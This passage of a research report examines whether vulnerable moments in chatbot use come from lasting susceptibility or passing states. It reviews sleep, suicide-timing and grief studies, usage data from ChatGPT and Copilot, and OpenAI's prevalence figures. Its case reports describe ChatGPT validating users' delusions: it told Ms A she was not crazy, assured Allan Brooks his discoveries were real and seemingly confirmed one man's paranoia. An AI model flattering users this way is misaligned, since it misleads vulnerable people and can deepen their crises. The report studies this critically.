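Sleep researchers have proposed that being awake at night can itself make a person vulnerable. *Nocturnal Wakefulness as a Previously Unrecognized Risk Factor for Suicide* (2016) raised this possibility, treating wakefulness as a vulnerability separate from insomnia or nightmares. Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues developed the idea into a hypothesis about what happens in the brain in *The Mind After Midnight* (2022).

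The hypothesis starts from the body clock, which prepares the brain for sleep at night whether or not the person is in bed. Between about one and four in the morning, good mood is at its lowest and bad mood peaks. People who are awake then pay more attention to neutral or negative information and give it too much weight. Changes in the brain's reward system make risky choices look more attractive. The prefrontal cortex, which normally restrains impulses and weighs long-term consequences, works less well after a day of use. Friends who might disagree with them are also asleep.

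Tubbs and colleagues illustrate this with a student who lies awake feeling lonely and thinking about failed relationships. The student concludes that all relationships will fail and starts to see suicide, previously unthinkable, as a way out. Carol's nights with her brother's text messages are similar, except that she arrives at a theory rather than a plan.

Some of the evidence for this comes from laboratory studies that kept healthy volunteers awake during their usual hours of sleep and found that their mood got worse. This matters for the state view because the hour affected people who were not ill. But the review also relies on studies that kept people up all night and tested their judgment the next day, which cannot separate the effect of the hour from that of lost sleep. Tubbs and colleagues write that every part of the hypothesis still needs testing.

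The largest body of evidence on night-time risk comes from death records. *Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used American data on 78,647 suicides between 2003 and 2017. The hourly count was highest at noon, and the six hours from 11 p.m. had the fewest deaths of any quarter of the day.

Few people are awake at three in the morning, though, and a person has to be awake to attempt suicide. Tubbs and colleagues therefore compared the deaths in each hour with the number of people awake, which they estimated from a national survey of how Americans spend their time. An hour with fewer deaths can still have a higher rate per waking person. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, they found that the risk at three in the morning was 5.2 times the average over the whole day.

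This does not mean that Carol's risk rises fivefold when she stays up. Despair keeps people awake, so people in despair make up a larger share of those awake at three in the morning than at noon. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are in despair and have ten times the risk of the others at every hour. At noon everyone is awake, and the average risk is 1.9 times that of a person not in despair. At three in the morning, 50 of the people in despair are awake, but only 25 of the other 900. The average risk among those awake is then 7, nearly four times the figure at noon, although nobody's risk has changed.

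The American data cannot rule this out. Tubbs and colleagues matched wakefulness data to deaths by age, sex, race and ethnicity. This does not distinguish people who are sleepless and depressed from night-shift nurses. They call for studies to confirm the result in individuals.

The night-time rise in risk was no steeper among people with a record of suicidal thoughts or attempts than among the rest, which suggests that the night is not dangerous only for people already known to be at risk. The rise was steeper among young people and people who were drunk. At about four in the morning, people aged 15 to 24 had roughly three times the risk of people aged 45 to 54. The risk for people with a high blood alcohol level peaked at one in the morning, at more than twice that of people who had not been drinking. Because youth lasts for years but drunkenness passes in hours, these data support a rule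 for young people as a group and a response to drunkenness only while it lasts.

The comparison between people with and without earlier suicide attempts is weaker than it looks. Everyone in the data had died, so it shows only when people died, not how likely they were to die. People with earlier attempts may be at much greater risk at all hours. The records also combine "no" and "unknown", so some people counted as having no earlier attempts probably had made one.

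Other evidence on the timing of suicidal thoughts is mixed. *The Mind After Midnight* cites an analysis of Reddit in which posts to a forum about suicide peaked between 2 and 5 a.m., while those to a general forum peaked between 8 and 11 p.m. Young people in *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* also described more suicidal thoughts when they were awake at night. Kleiman and colleagues tested for a steady rise or fall in suicidal thoughts over the day and found none, but their test would have missed a peak in the small hours that faded by breakfast.

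The pattern was different at Crisis Text Line, where volunteers answer text messages from people in distress at any hour. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) reports that the share of conversations involving suicidal thoughts was highest in the morning, at 28%, and dropped to 22% in the afternoon. This suggests that night may not be the most dangerous time for everyone.

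This is weak evidence against the night hypothesis. If lonely and anxious people also send more messages at night, conversations about suicide can become more frequent and still make up a smaller share of the total. The data also cover only people who decided to ask for help, and Zhang and colleagues did not set out to study suicide risk by the hour. Their figures do show that suicidal thoughts are common in the conversations of people in crisis at all hours. A safeguard that relied only on the time of day would therefore miss many of them, regardless of when people in trouble turn to chatbots.

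### The months after a death

Grief lasts too long to study with a month of phone prompts, so researchers interview the same people months apart. In 2002 the psychologist George Bonanno and colleagues published results for 205 older Americans who had lost a husband or wife. Interviewers had asked them about symptoms of depression before the death, and asked again 6 and 18 months after it.

Nearly half had few symptoms at any of the three interviews. About 11% became depressed after the death and had recovered by the last interview, the course many people expect grief to take. About 16% became depressed and stayed that way. Another 8% had been depressed all along, and 10% had been depressed before the death and felt better after it.

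Only about one in ten of these people clearly became depressed and then recovered. More either stayed well or stayed ill, which supports the view that people differ in lasting ways. But an interview every few months can miss a lot. An interviewer who visited Carol in September, six months after her brother's death, might well have missed her bad April and put her among those who coped throughout. People with few symptoms of depression can also still be grieving, longing for the dead every evening while they eat, sleep and go to work.

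Some people's grief does not ease, and psychiatrists call this prolonged grief disorder. The World Health Organization's classification requires intense and disabling grief for at least six months, and the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires a year for adults. In 2017 Marie Lundorff and colleagues pooled earlier studies, mostly of natural deaths, and estimated that about 10% of bereaved adults develop the disorder. Djelantik and colleagues later estimated that nearly half do after accidents, disasters, suicides and killings.

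The gap between 10% and nearly half suggests that the kind of death, which is part of a person's situation rather than her character, matters a great deal. Grief that has lasted two years, like a depression in its third year, is hard to tell from a lasting trait, even though the grief began on a particular day.

### Stress and lost sleep

Stress in the laboratory has a small effect on judgment. Researchers typically make volunteers give a speech to stern judges or hold a hand in icy water, then have them gamble for money. In a 2016 analysis of such experiments, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand found that stressed people made somewhat worse and riskier choices, with an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed volunteer would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. However,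 icy water is a poor substitute for the threat of losing a job, and ethics committees do not let researchers put volunteers under that kind of stress.

The evidence on lost sleep is stronger. *The Mind After Midnight* reviews experiments in which sleep-deprived people had trouble holding information in mind, suppressing unwanted thoughts, holding back responses, and changing a decision that was no longer working. They took risks that lost them money overall. Sleep loss also made people more depressed, anxious or suspicious. Some volunteers were soldiers or doctors, who are used to working while tired. Two sleepless nights, like Carol's in April, could therefore plausibly impair the judgment of somebody with no psychiatric history.

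*Suggestibility*, a readiness to accept what somebody else says, differs from poor judgment and may matter more for chatbots, since the danger in Carol's case is that she will accept an alarming idea the program offers her. In 2016 Steven Frenda and colleagues tested something close to suggestibility. They warned 88 volunteers never to press the Escape key during a computer task, because doing so would destroy data. Some of the volunteers later slept in the laboratory and others stayed up all night. In the morning the researchers asked each of them to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. Half of the sleepless volunteers signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept.

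That is a large difference, and it appeared in ordinary volunteers. But it comes from one small experiment in which people had little to lose by giving in. Some may also have signed the form to get home to bed, without believing what it said.

*Ego depletion*, a popular explanation for why tired people give in, is now poorly supported. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, so a person who has resisted temptation all day has less left in the evening. Many experiments seemed to support it, but in 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues organised a joint test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and the average effect was close to zero. The findings on lost sleep do not depend on this theory, and people may still be easier to persuade after a hard day, but ego depletion is no longer a good reason to expect that.

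### A lasting tendency and a passing trigger

Clinical psychologists have long combined the two pictures of vulnerability in the *diathesis-stress model*. A diathesis is a lasting predisposition, which this report calls standing susceptibility. In this model, a person becomes ill when a stressor is severe enough given her predisposition. Luna's account of layers has the same structure, with a disposition that stays dormant until something triggers it.

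In the simplest model, a person's starting level of vulnerability and the stress of events add up. Suppose that anyone whose total reaches 10 enters a vulnerable state, and that Anne starts at 6 and her sister Carol at 2. A quarrel at work adds 5, which takes Anne to 11 but Carol only to 7. Their brother's death adds 9, which takes Anne to 15 and Carol to 11. An observer who saw the sisters only after quarrels would conclude that Anne belongs to a vulnerable group and Carol does not. After the funeral, the same observer would conclude that anyone can become vulnerable.

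Whether vulnerability in a population looks more like a fixed group or a passing state therefore depends partly on what happens to people. Vulnerable states will be concentrated among people like Anne if most follow small, frequent setbacks, but spread much more widely if most follow deaths, divorces and sleepless weeks. A recession or a pandemic might shift the balance even if neither sister changes.

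Kleiman and Nock describe a version of this idea for suicide, called *fluid vulnerability theory*, in which each person has a baseline level of suicidal thinking and crises are temporary peaks above it. The momentary studies fit this reasonably well. Differences in baseline would produce the large share of variation that is between people, and the peaks would produce much of the rest. In one study of 30 adolescents who had injured themselves, suicidal thoughts occurred about once a week, and nearly three quarters of the episodes lasted less than an hour.

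The model reconciles the two pictures in principle but leaves open how much weight each should get, since it would be consistent with a within-person share of 10% or of 90%. It is also too easy to apply in hindsight. If Carol breaks down, one can say that she must have been predisposed, and if she copes, that she was not. To test the model, researchers have to measure the predisposition before the stressor arrives.

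In a famous 2003 study, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with a particular variant of a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The finding suggested that a blood test could identify people more prone to depression under stress. But in 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested this interaction, along with similar claims about other well-known genes, in much larger samples and found no support for them.

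Some predispositions to depression are inherited, but no single gene identifies the people who have them. A history like Anne's, with two earlier episodes of depression, is a more useful sign. The history that would put her on a list of vulnerable users is a record of two vulnerable states she has already been through.

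## Do vulnerable moments with chatbots come from ordinary users or from a known risk group?

Psychologists took most of their hourly measurements before people had chatbots to confide in. To learn who is vulnerable when talking to a chatbot, some researchers collect users' everyday conversations, and others describe people who were hospitalized or whose cases were reported in the news.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations donated by 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep, have troubled a person in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more means at least moderate symptoms, though it is not a diagnosis.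 195 participants scored 10 or more and 571 scored less.

A language model sorted the conversations by topic and tone, and Sehgal and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations in each category. The table gives the average shares for people's whole histories and for the last 14 days before the questionnaire.

| Share of a person's conversations | Whole history, score under 10 | Whole history, score 10 or more | Last 14 days, score under 10 | Last 14 days, score 10 or more |
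|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| About a problem with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Showing lasting self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.4% |

People with more symptoms used ChatGPT more at night and talked to it more about their troubles. This supports the view that vulnerable moments come from a known risk group, but their use overlapped a great deal with that of people with fewer symptoms. About 94% of their conversations were about subjects other than mental health. There were also so many more people with fewer symptoms that most conversations about mental health would still come from them.

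The higher scorers' troubles also seemed to recur. Among people who had used ChatGPT in at least six different months, higher scorers had more months in which over 5% of their conversations were about mental health. A lasting susceptibility would produce this pattern. But the typical participant had only about eight conversations per active month, so a single conversation about mental health could put a month above 5%.

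Sehgal and colleagues then tested whether a program could tell from people's language who had scored 10 or more. Their best version, which counted categories of words such as pronouns and expressions of anxiety, reached an AUROC of 0.591. AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen higher scorer above a randomly chosen lower scorer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. At its standard setting, the program would have flagged roughly 279 of the 766 people. About 95 of those were higher scorers, compared with about 71 if the 279 had been picked at random. The program also missed about 100 higher scorers, and Sehgal and colleagues concluded that it was too weak for screening.

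ChatGPT responded similarly to the two groups. In conversations about health or mental health, it recommended a professional 16.0% of the time to lower scorers and 16.9% to higher scorers. Sehgal and colleagues point out that someone who keeps returning for support may look ordinary in any single message, even though the pattern is clear over a year.

### One score for many months of conversations

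Depression can last for weeks or years, and a single score doesn't show which. Suppose Carol had taken part in this study. If she had been tested in April, she would probably have scored above 10, and the study would have counted her January requests for spreadsheet formulas as a depressed person's conversations. If she had been tested in October, she would have scored low, and the study would have counted her conversations from sleepless nights in April as those of someone without depression. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than depressed and undepressed periods are.

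The last two columns of the table partly address this problem. The gap in night use between the groups was 4.5 percentage points over the whole history and 5.1 points in the last 14 days, so the higher scorers had apparently been using ChatGPT more at night for a long time. If depression affected different people every few weeks, those who scored high in spring 2026 would have been much like everyone else a year earlier. Their unusual use of ChatGPT would then have shown up mainly in the last 14 days and almost vanished over the whole history.

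Self-blame and hopelessness look more like a passing state, because the gap was 1.3 points over the whole history but 2.5 points in the last fortnight. The gap for loneliness was also larger in the last fortnight. These differences could easily be due to chance, since the typical participant had only seven conversations in those two weeks. A gap over the whole history also doesn't prove a lasting trait, because a person may have been depressed throughout that period.

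The study doesn't establish why people were awake, though Sehgal and colleagues mention insomnia, shift work, caring for somebody, and ordinary differences in routine. The sample is also unlikely to include many people at their most vulnerable. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and had to use ChatGPT at least once a week. People may not fill in surveys during a crisis, or want to give a university a conversation they are ashamed of.

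### What people ask Copilot at night

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, breaks down a far larger number of conversations by hour of day. It covers 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour. Religion and philosophy rose in the topic ranking during the night and stayed high until dawn.

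These are rankings, though, so a topic can move up because others become less common. People ask fewer questions about work at three in the morning, so philosophy could rank higher then even if fewer people ask about it than at noon.

In a second Microsoft AI analysis, *Health Check*, emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of health queries in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. The data covered more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, according to *How people use Copilot for Health*. Questions about the meaning of physical symptoms also became more common at night. Microsoft AI suggests that people ask Copilot when they can't easily reach a clinician, friends or family.

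The rise from 3.4% to 5.2% could mean that people change at night, or that different people are awake, as with the night-time suicide rate. The ChatGPT histories allow a rough check. If all 766 participants had used ChatGPT equally often, the higher scorers would account for about a quarter of daytime conversations and a third of those at night. If each group also talked about mental health at the rate in the table at all hours, the change in who was awake would raise the overall share of mental-health conversations from about 3.7% to 4.0%.

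That is a much smaller rise than Microsoft found, which gives some reason to think that people's concerns shift at night. The comparison is rough because Copilot and ChatGPT may have different users, and because the Copilot figure is a share of health queries alone, so it would also rise if people left insurance questions until morning. A depression score also misses other ways in which night users may differ. Microsoft sampled conversations without following individual people, so its figures cannot show whether the same person asked for different things at noon and at midnight.

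People also discuss different things with a chatbot when they give it different roles. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another analysis of donated histories, found that mental health was the subject of 24.3% of the conversations in which participants treated ChatGPT as a companion. When they treated it as an assistant, they mostly gave it tasks such as drafting emails and translating. One person can do both in a day, so these categories sort conversations rather than people.

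### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who said they had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and asked each person about the occasion they remembered best. They define a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, which makes it a vulnerable state by definition. They also interviewed 16 people who work in mental health.

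Respondents said they turned to a chatbot because they had no access to a professional, did not want to burden others, or feared stigma. Ajmani and colleagues treat turning to a chatbot as a way of seeking help. The experts they interviewed considered human contact essential in a crisis, so the paper recommends that chatbots prepare users to reach out to someone.

Some of these reasons could disappear by morning, when a friend wakes up, but others last much longer. A person who can't afford a therapist in March probably can't afford one in October either, and the respondents tended to have low incomes. Even if the crisis is brief, the lack of alternatives that leads someone to a chatbot may be a lasting disadvantage that a list of vulnerable groups could pick up.

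The 53 accounts cannot show how many people in crisis had a psychiatric history. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity whose readers are more likely than most people to have been unwell or to know someone who has. Respondents also had to recognise that they had been in a crisis, so Carol, who typed in April that she had never felt so clear, would not have answered the invitation.

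Talking to a chatbot about mental health is too common to identify a small group. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people had done so. These surveys covered the general population in Germany and Britain, and chatbot users in the United States. The paper adds that there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients, so they can't yet be properly compared with everyone else.

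### Four profiles of companion users

The best evidence that people differ in lasting ways comes from companion chatbots, which play a character such as a friend, a mentor or a villain. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults in Australia who already used such chatbots. The day before the study began, participants answered questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety. For the next week they chatted with a character on a website the researchers had built, and rated their mood three times a day by choosing an emoji. They then stopped for a week. They took the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, at the start and after each week.

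A clustering program grouped the participants with similar scores into four profiles. The "Healthy" profile had 57 people with low scores on all three questionnaires. Another 23 had high scores on all three, 12 were mainly anxious, and 10 were lonely and anxious with moderate symptoms of depression, a profile Deng and colleagues call "Mild Distress".

Mood tended to rise during each day's chatting in every profile. Over the week, however, the healthy participants had the highest and steadiest average mood, while all three vulnerable profiles went through a decline. In the two profiles with the most symptoms of depression, PHQ-8 scores fell during the week of chatting. The Mild Distress group's scores rose again once the chatting stopped. Deng and colleagues sorted people on one day and found differences between them over the next two weeks, as the group view predicts.

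The differences in average mood are fairly convincing, but the differences in steadiness are less so, because an average over 10 people fluctuates about 2.4 times as much as an average over 57, even when every individual is equally steady. The PHQ-8 results are also in doubt. People with unusually high scores on one day tend to score lower the next time anyway, and the study had no comparison group that did not chat. For the rise in the Mild Distress group, Deng and colleagues report a Z statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040, but a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which would make the rise quite compatible with chance.

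The profiles may not be lasting characteristics either, since they depend on scores from a single day. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a current serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. Forty-five of the remaining 102 participants still fit a vulnerable profile, so a list based on current diagnosis or treatment would have missed most or all of them.

Deng and colleagues also ran 17,305 exchanges through an automated filter and checked the results by hand. They flagged 24.1% of the healthy group's exchanges, compared with about 6% to 12% in the other profiles, so a company that used flagged messages to find vulnerable users would have picked out the wrong people. Most of the flagged material was violence or harassment, often as part of a story, such as one in which a participant and a villain describe a sword fight.

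Flags for self-harm were rare, with 36 in the healthy group and 26 in the group with high scores on all three questionnaires. The second group had nearly twice as many per person. The flags are hard to interpret. For example, one marks a question asking a television character whether he would rather die or go to prison.

### A dead brother and two sleepless nights

In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a real patient, whom they call Ms A, whose story is close to Carol's. She was a 26-year-old medical professional in the United States. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took a stimulant, but not of psychosis or mania. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

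After 36 hours without proper sleep while on call, Ms A began using ChatGPT for various tasks, including finding out whether her brother had left an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also listed traces he had left online and told her about "digital resurrection tools". As she became convinced she could speak to him, it reassured her she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing ChatGPT was testing her.

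Her delusions cleared up with medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by plane, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she spent three days in hospital.

Both episodes followed lost sleep, and she recovered completely in between, so each looks like a passing state of vulnerability. But most people who miss a night's sleep do not come to believe a dead relative is speaking to them through a computer, and this happened to her twice. She also told her doctors that she had long been prone to magical thinking. Before the first episode, a list of people with a history of psychosis would have left her out, while a list of everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would have included her along with a large part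 of the population.

Pierre and colleagues do not reject either reading. They think the chat logs show that ChatGPT helped form Ms A's first delusion. Her second arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, after OpenAI replaced the model with one she found "much harder to manipulate". They accept that this makes the chatbot's role look more like coincidence. They also name her mood disorder, the stimulant and lack of sleep as possible contributors. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

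Pierre and colleagues recommended teaching people more about AI as one way to prevent such cases. Jutla objected in a letter to the journal, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*. Ms A's history supports this objection. She had studied and worked with language models, but knowing how they functioned did not protect her after two nights without sleep.

### A spiral that began with a question about pi

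Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, was in no obvious crisis when he asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming uses. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it kept telling him that it was. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his story in the New York Times that August.

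Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness, according to the newspaper. But a psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also noted his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, and how little he was eating and sleeping. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot misled a healthy man or worsened a mania that was already beginning.

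Brooks had not been bereaved or lost his job before his conversations with the chatbot. If he became vulnerable, it may have happened during them, as the long hours cut into his sleep and the lack of sleep weakened his judgment. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general pattern in which a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and may first use the chatbot compulsively, sleep poorly and withdraw from other people.

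This complicates the idea that people are already vulnerable when they start talking to a chatbot. Brooks might have reported no problems on a questionnaire before he first asked about pi, but two weeks later he might have reported that he was hardly sleeping. Researchers who surveyed him only the second time could mistake an effect of the conversations for their cause.

### Other cases, and what they have in common

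Some later cases are better evidence of an existing illness than of harm from chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with previous treatment for social anxiety. Doctors had diagnosed his first psychosis and started him on medication before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot therefore did not start the illness, though it may have hindered his recovery.

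Drugs are a competing explanation in two reports. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treated a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They judged the chatbot to be one factor among several. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe a case that coincided with a drug-induced psychosis. Intoxication is brief, so both cases are compatible with a passing state of vulnerability, although repeated drug use can itself be a lasting characteristic.

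Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that encouraged her to think she had supernatural powers. She reached hospital after a week of total insomnia and bouts of confusion, and she had a slight fever, so doctors also looked for a physical illness. A rule for minors would have covered her from the start of the three months, well before anyone could have seen the insomnia.

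Other people had no psychiatric history. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who became psychotic after several stresses built up. She took no drugs and had always done well at work, but she was a socially anxious perfectionist whose mother had been treated for depression. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discuss a 29-year-old mother, also with no psychiatric history, who asked ChatGPT for advice about her marriage and came to believe that her true partner was a "guardian" from another plane of reality.

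The three cases Morrin and colleagues describe that ended in death give more support to the group view. A 16-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and a man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder provoked police into killing him. A list of at-risk groups would have included both. In the third case, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had appeared to confirm his paranoid suspicions of her.

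In nearly every case that doctors have examined closely, they have found something in the patient's past that might have made psychosis more likely. This is hardly surprising, because Pierre and colleagues' list of possible predisposing factors covers almost everybody, as do the ethicists' lists of vulnerable groups. It includes recent stress, caffeine, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief.

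In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and make things up. This is the diathesis-stress model with a chatbot added to the stressors. It fits the cases well but, like the original model, leaves open how much of the risk comes from the user's past.

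### How a case gets into print

The share of reported patients who had an earlier diagnosis depends heavily on which cases are published. Suppose 100 people develop delusions while using chatbots, 70 with a psychiatric history and 30 without. Journals and newspapers are unlikely to cover a man with long-standing schizophrenia whose delusions involve a chatbot, but both might cover a healthy professional who loses touch with reality in a week. If one in ten of the first group and half of the second are published, readers will see 7 people with a history and 15 without. They would conclude that about two thirds of victims were previously healthy, when the true figure is 30%.

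Hospital records have the opposite bias. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. All 38 were already psychiatric patients because the search covered nobody else. Evidence from lawsuits can be biased in either direction. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI from November 2025. In such cases, the plaintiff has a reason to stress that the user was healthy before, and the company has a reason to look for earlier illness.

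The literature that collects these cases also contains less evidence than it appears to. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists a letter from experts as case 21 and a review of other papers as case 22. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* mentions that Pierre, one of the best-known researchers on the subject, has seen only a handful of patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, warns that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

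The answer probably depends on how serious the moment is. Sad or lonely conversations are common, and many must come from people who wouldn't be on any list of at-risk users. The higher scorers in the ChatGPT histories had more of these conversations, but the difference was too small for a program to identify them reliably. For delusions and suicide, existing susceptibility probably matters more, with lost sleep, drugs or weeks of immersion setting off the crisis. Ms A's case is good evidence that someone with no history of psychosis can become psychotic. The evidence that this happens to people with no susceptibility at all is much weaker, because it depends on nobody having missed anything in their past.

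### The study that would settle it

Sehgal and colleagues had long records of natural use but only one measure of each person's state. Deng and colleagues measured people's state repeatedly, but only for two weeks, and told them when to chat. A better study would combine long records of natural use with repeated measures. It would recruit ordinary users, record their psychiatric history at the start, and follow them for a year or more, long enough for some to lose a relative or a job. Participants would donate their conversations throughout and answer short questions about sleep, mood and loneliness every few days.

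Researchers could then separate the effect of being a particular kind of person from the effect of having a bad week. In the simplest version, the risk of a harmful conversation for person $i$ in week $t$ is

$$y_{it} = a + b_{\text{state}}\,(x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + b_{\text{person}}\,\bar{x}_i + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the sleep that person $i$ loses per night in week $t$, $\bar{x}_i$ is that person's average over the year, $a$ is a constant and $e_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. Suppose Carol loses half an hour a night on average but four hours a night in one week of April, while Anne loses two hours a night all year. If $b_{\text{state}}$ is large and $b_{\text{person}}$ is close to zero, the risk is highest in Carol's bad week, because she loses 3.5 hours more per night than usual. If $b_{\text{person}}$ is large and $b_{\text{state}}$ is close to zero, Anne is at higher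 risk than Carol all year, and Carol's bad week is no riskier than her other weeks.

The order of events would also matter. If Carol's sleep worsens first and her conversations become longer and stranger afterwards, she brought her vulnerability to the chatbot. If the long conversations come first, as they may have with Brooks, the chatbot helped cause it. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. They also want to know how people sleep that night. They doubt transcripts are enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

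A study of a few thousand people could produce enough suicidal crises to analyse. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would imply about 78 such weeks among 1,000 people followed for a year. Researchers would want to know whether those weeks came from 78 people or from ten. New cases of psychosis are too rare for this approach. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise and ask patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to health records. Comparing these patients with others admitted at the same time whose delusions did not involve a chatbot would help show what was unusual about the first group.

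Researchers who read a participant's suicidal messages as they arrived would have to intervene, which would change the outcome they were trying to measure. But donated conversations have an advantage over phone prompts. People in the suicide studies may have ignored the prompts when they felt worst, and someone who ignores a questionnaire at such a moment may still be typing to ChatGPT.

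## What does a published prevalence figure count?

Chatbot companies hold the long records that such a study would need, but they have published few figures from them. The most widely cited figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025 alongside changes to how ChatGPT answers people in distress. OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and how many messages contain such signs.

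| Kind of trouble | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (possibly heightened) | 0.03% |

The shares of users count *user-weeks*, each of which is one user active in one week. Someone who writes a single suicidal message in a week adds one user-week to the total, and so does someone who writes about suicide every day that week. A person who does either in ten different weeks adds ten.

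Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the three shares would count some people more than once, because a user can show more than one kind of sign. The share of users who show at least one kind is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because even a user in trouble also writes about other things. ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo, so 0.01% is 1.8 million messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about three for each of the 560,000 users with such signs, while the average user sends about 22 messages a week in total. Dividing messages by users in this way would be misleading for suicide, because the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users includes only explicit ones.

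OpenAI called these results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially. Such conversations are so rare that a small difference in method can greatly change the result, and the company said its later figures might not be comparable. It also counted signs in what people typed rather than diagnoses. Clinicians who helped with the work agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's answers were acceptable, so their agreement doesn't show how reliably anyone can identify a suicidal user.

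No company seems to have published a newer share of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week but didn't repeat or revise the shares. If 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. Google had released no comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini, by May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

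Researchers therefore keep using the figures from October 2025. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots while suicidal or mentally ill, cites the 0.15% and calls it a "substantial population". That is fair for any one week, but "population" suggests a fixed set of people, and OpenAI's figure cannot show that there is one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that 243 million people in the United States used chatbots each week by December 2025. It applies the same share to them, which gives about 365,000 people with explicit signs, and then scales this up to conversations per month. It warns that one user may have several such conversations, and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once.

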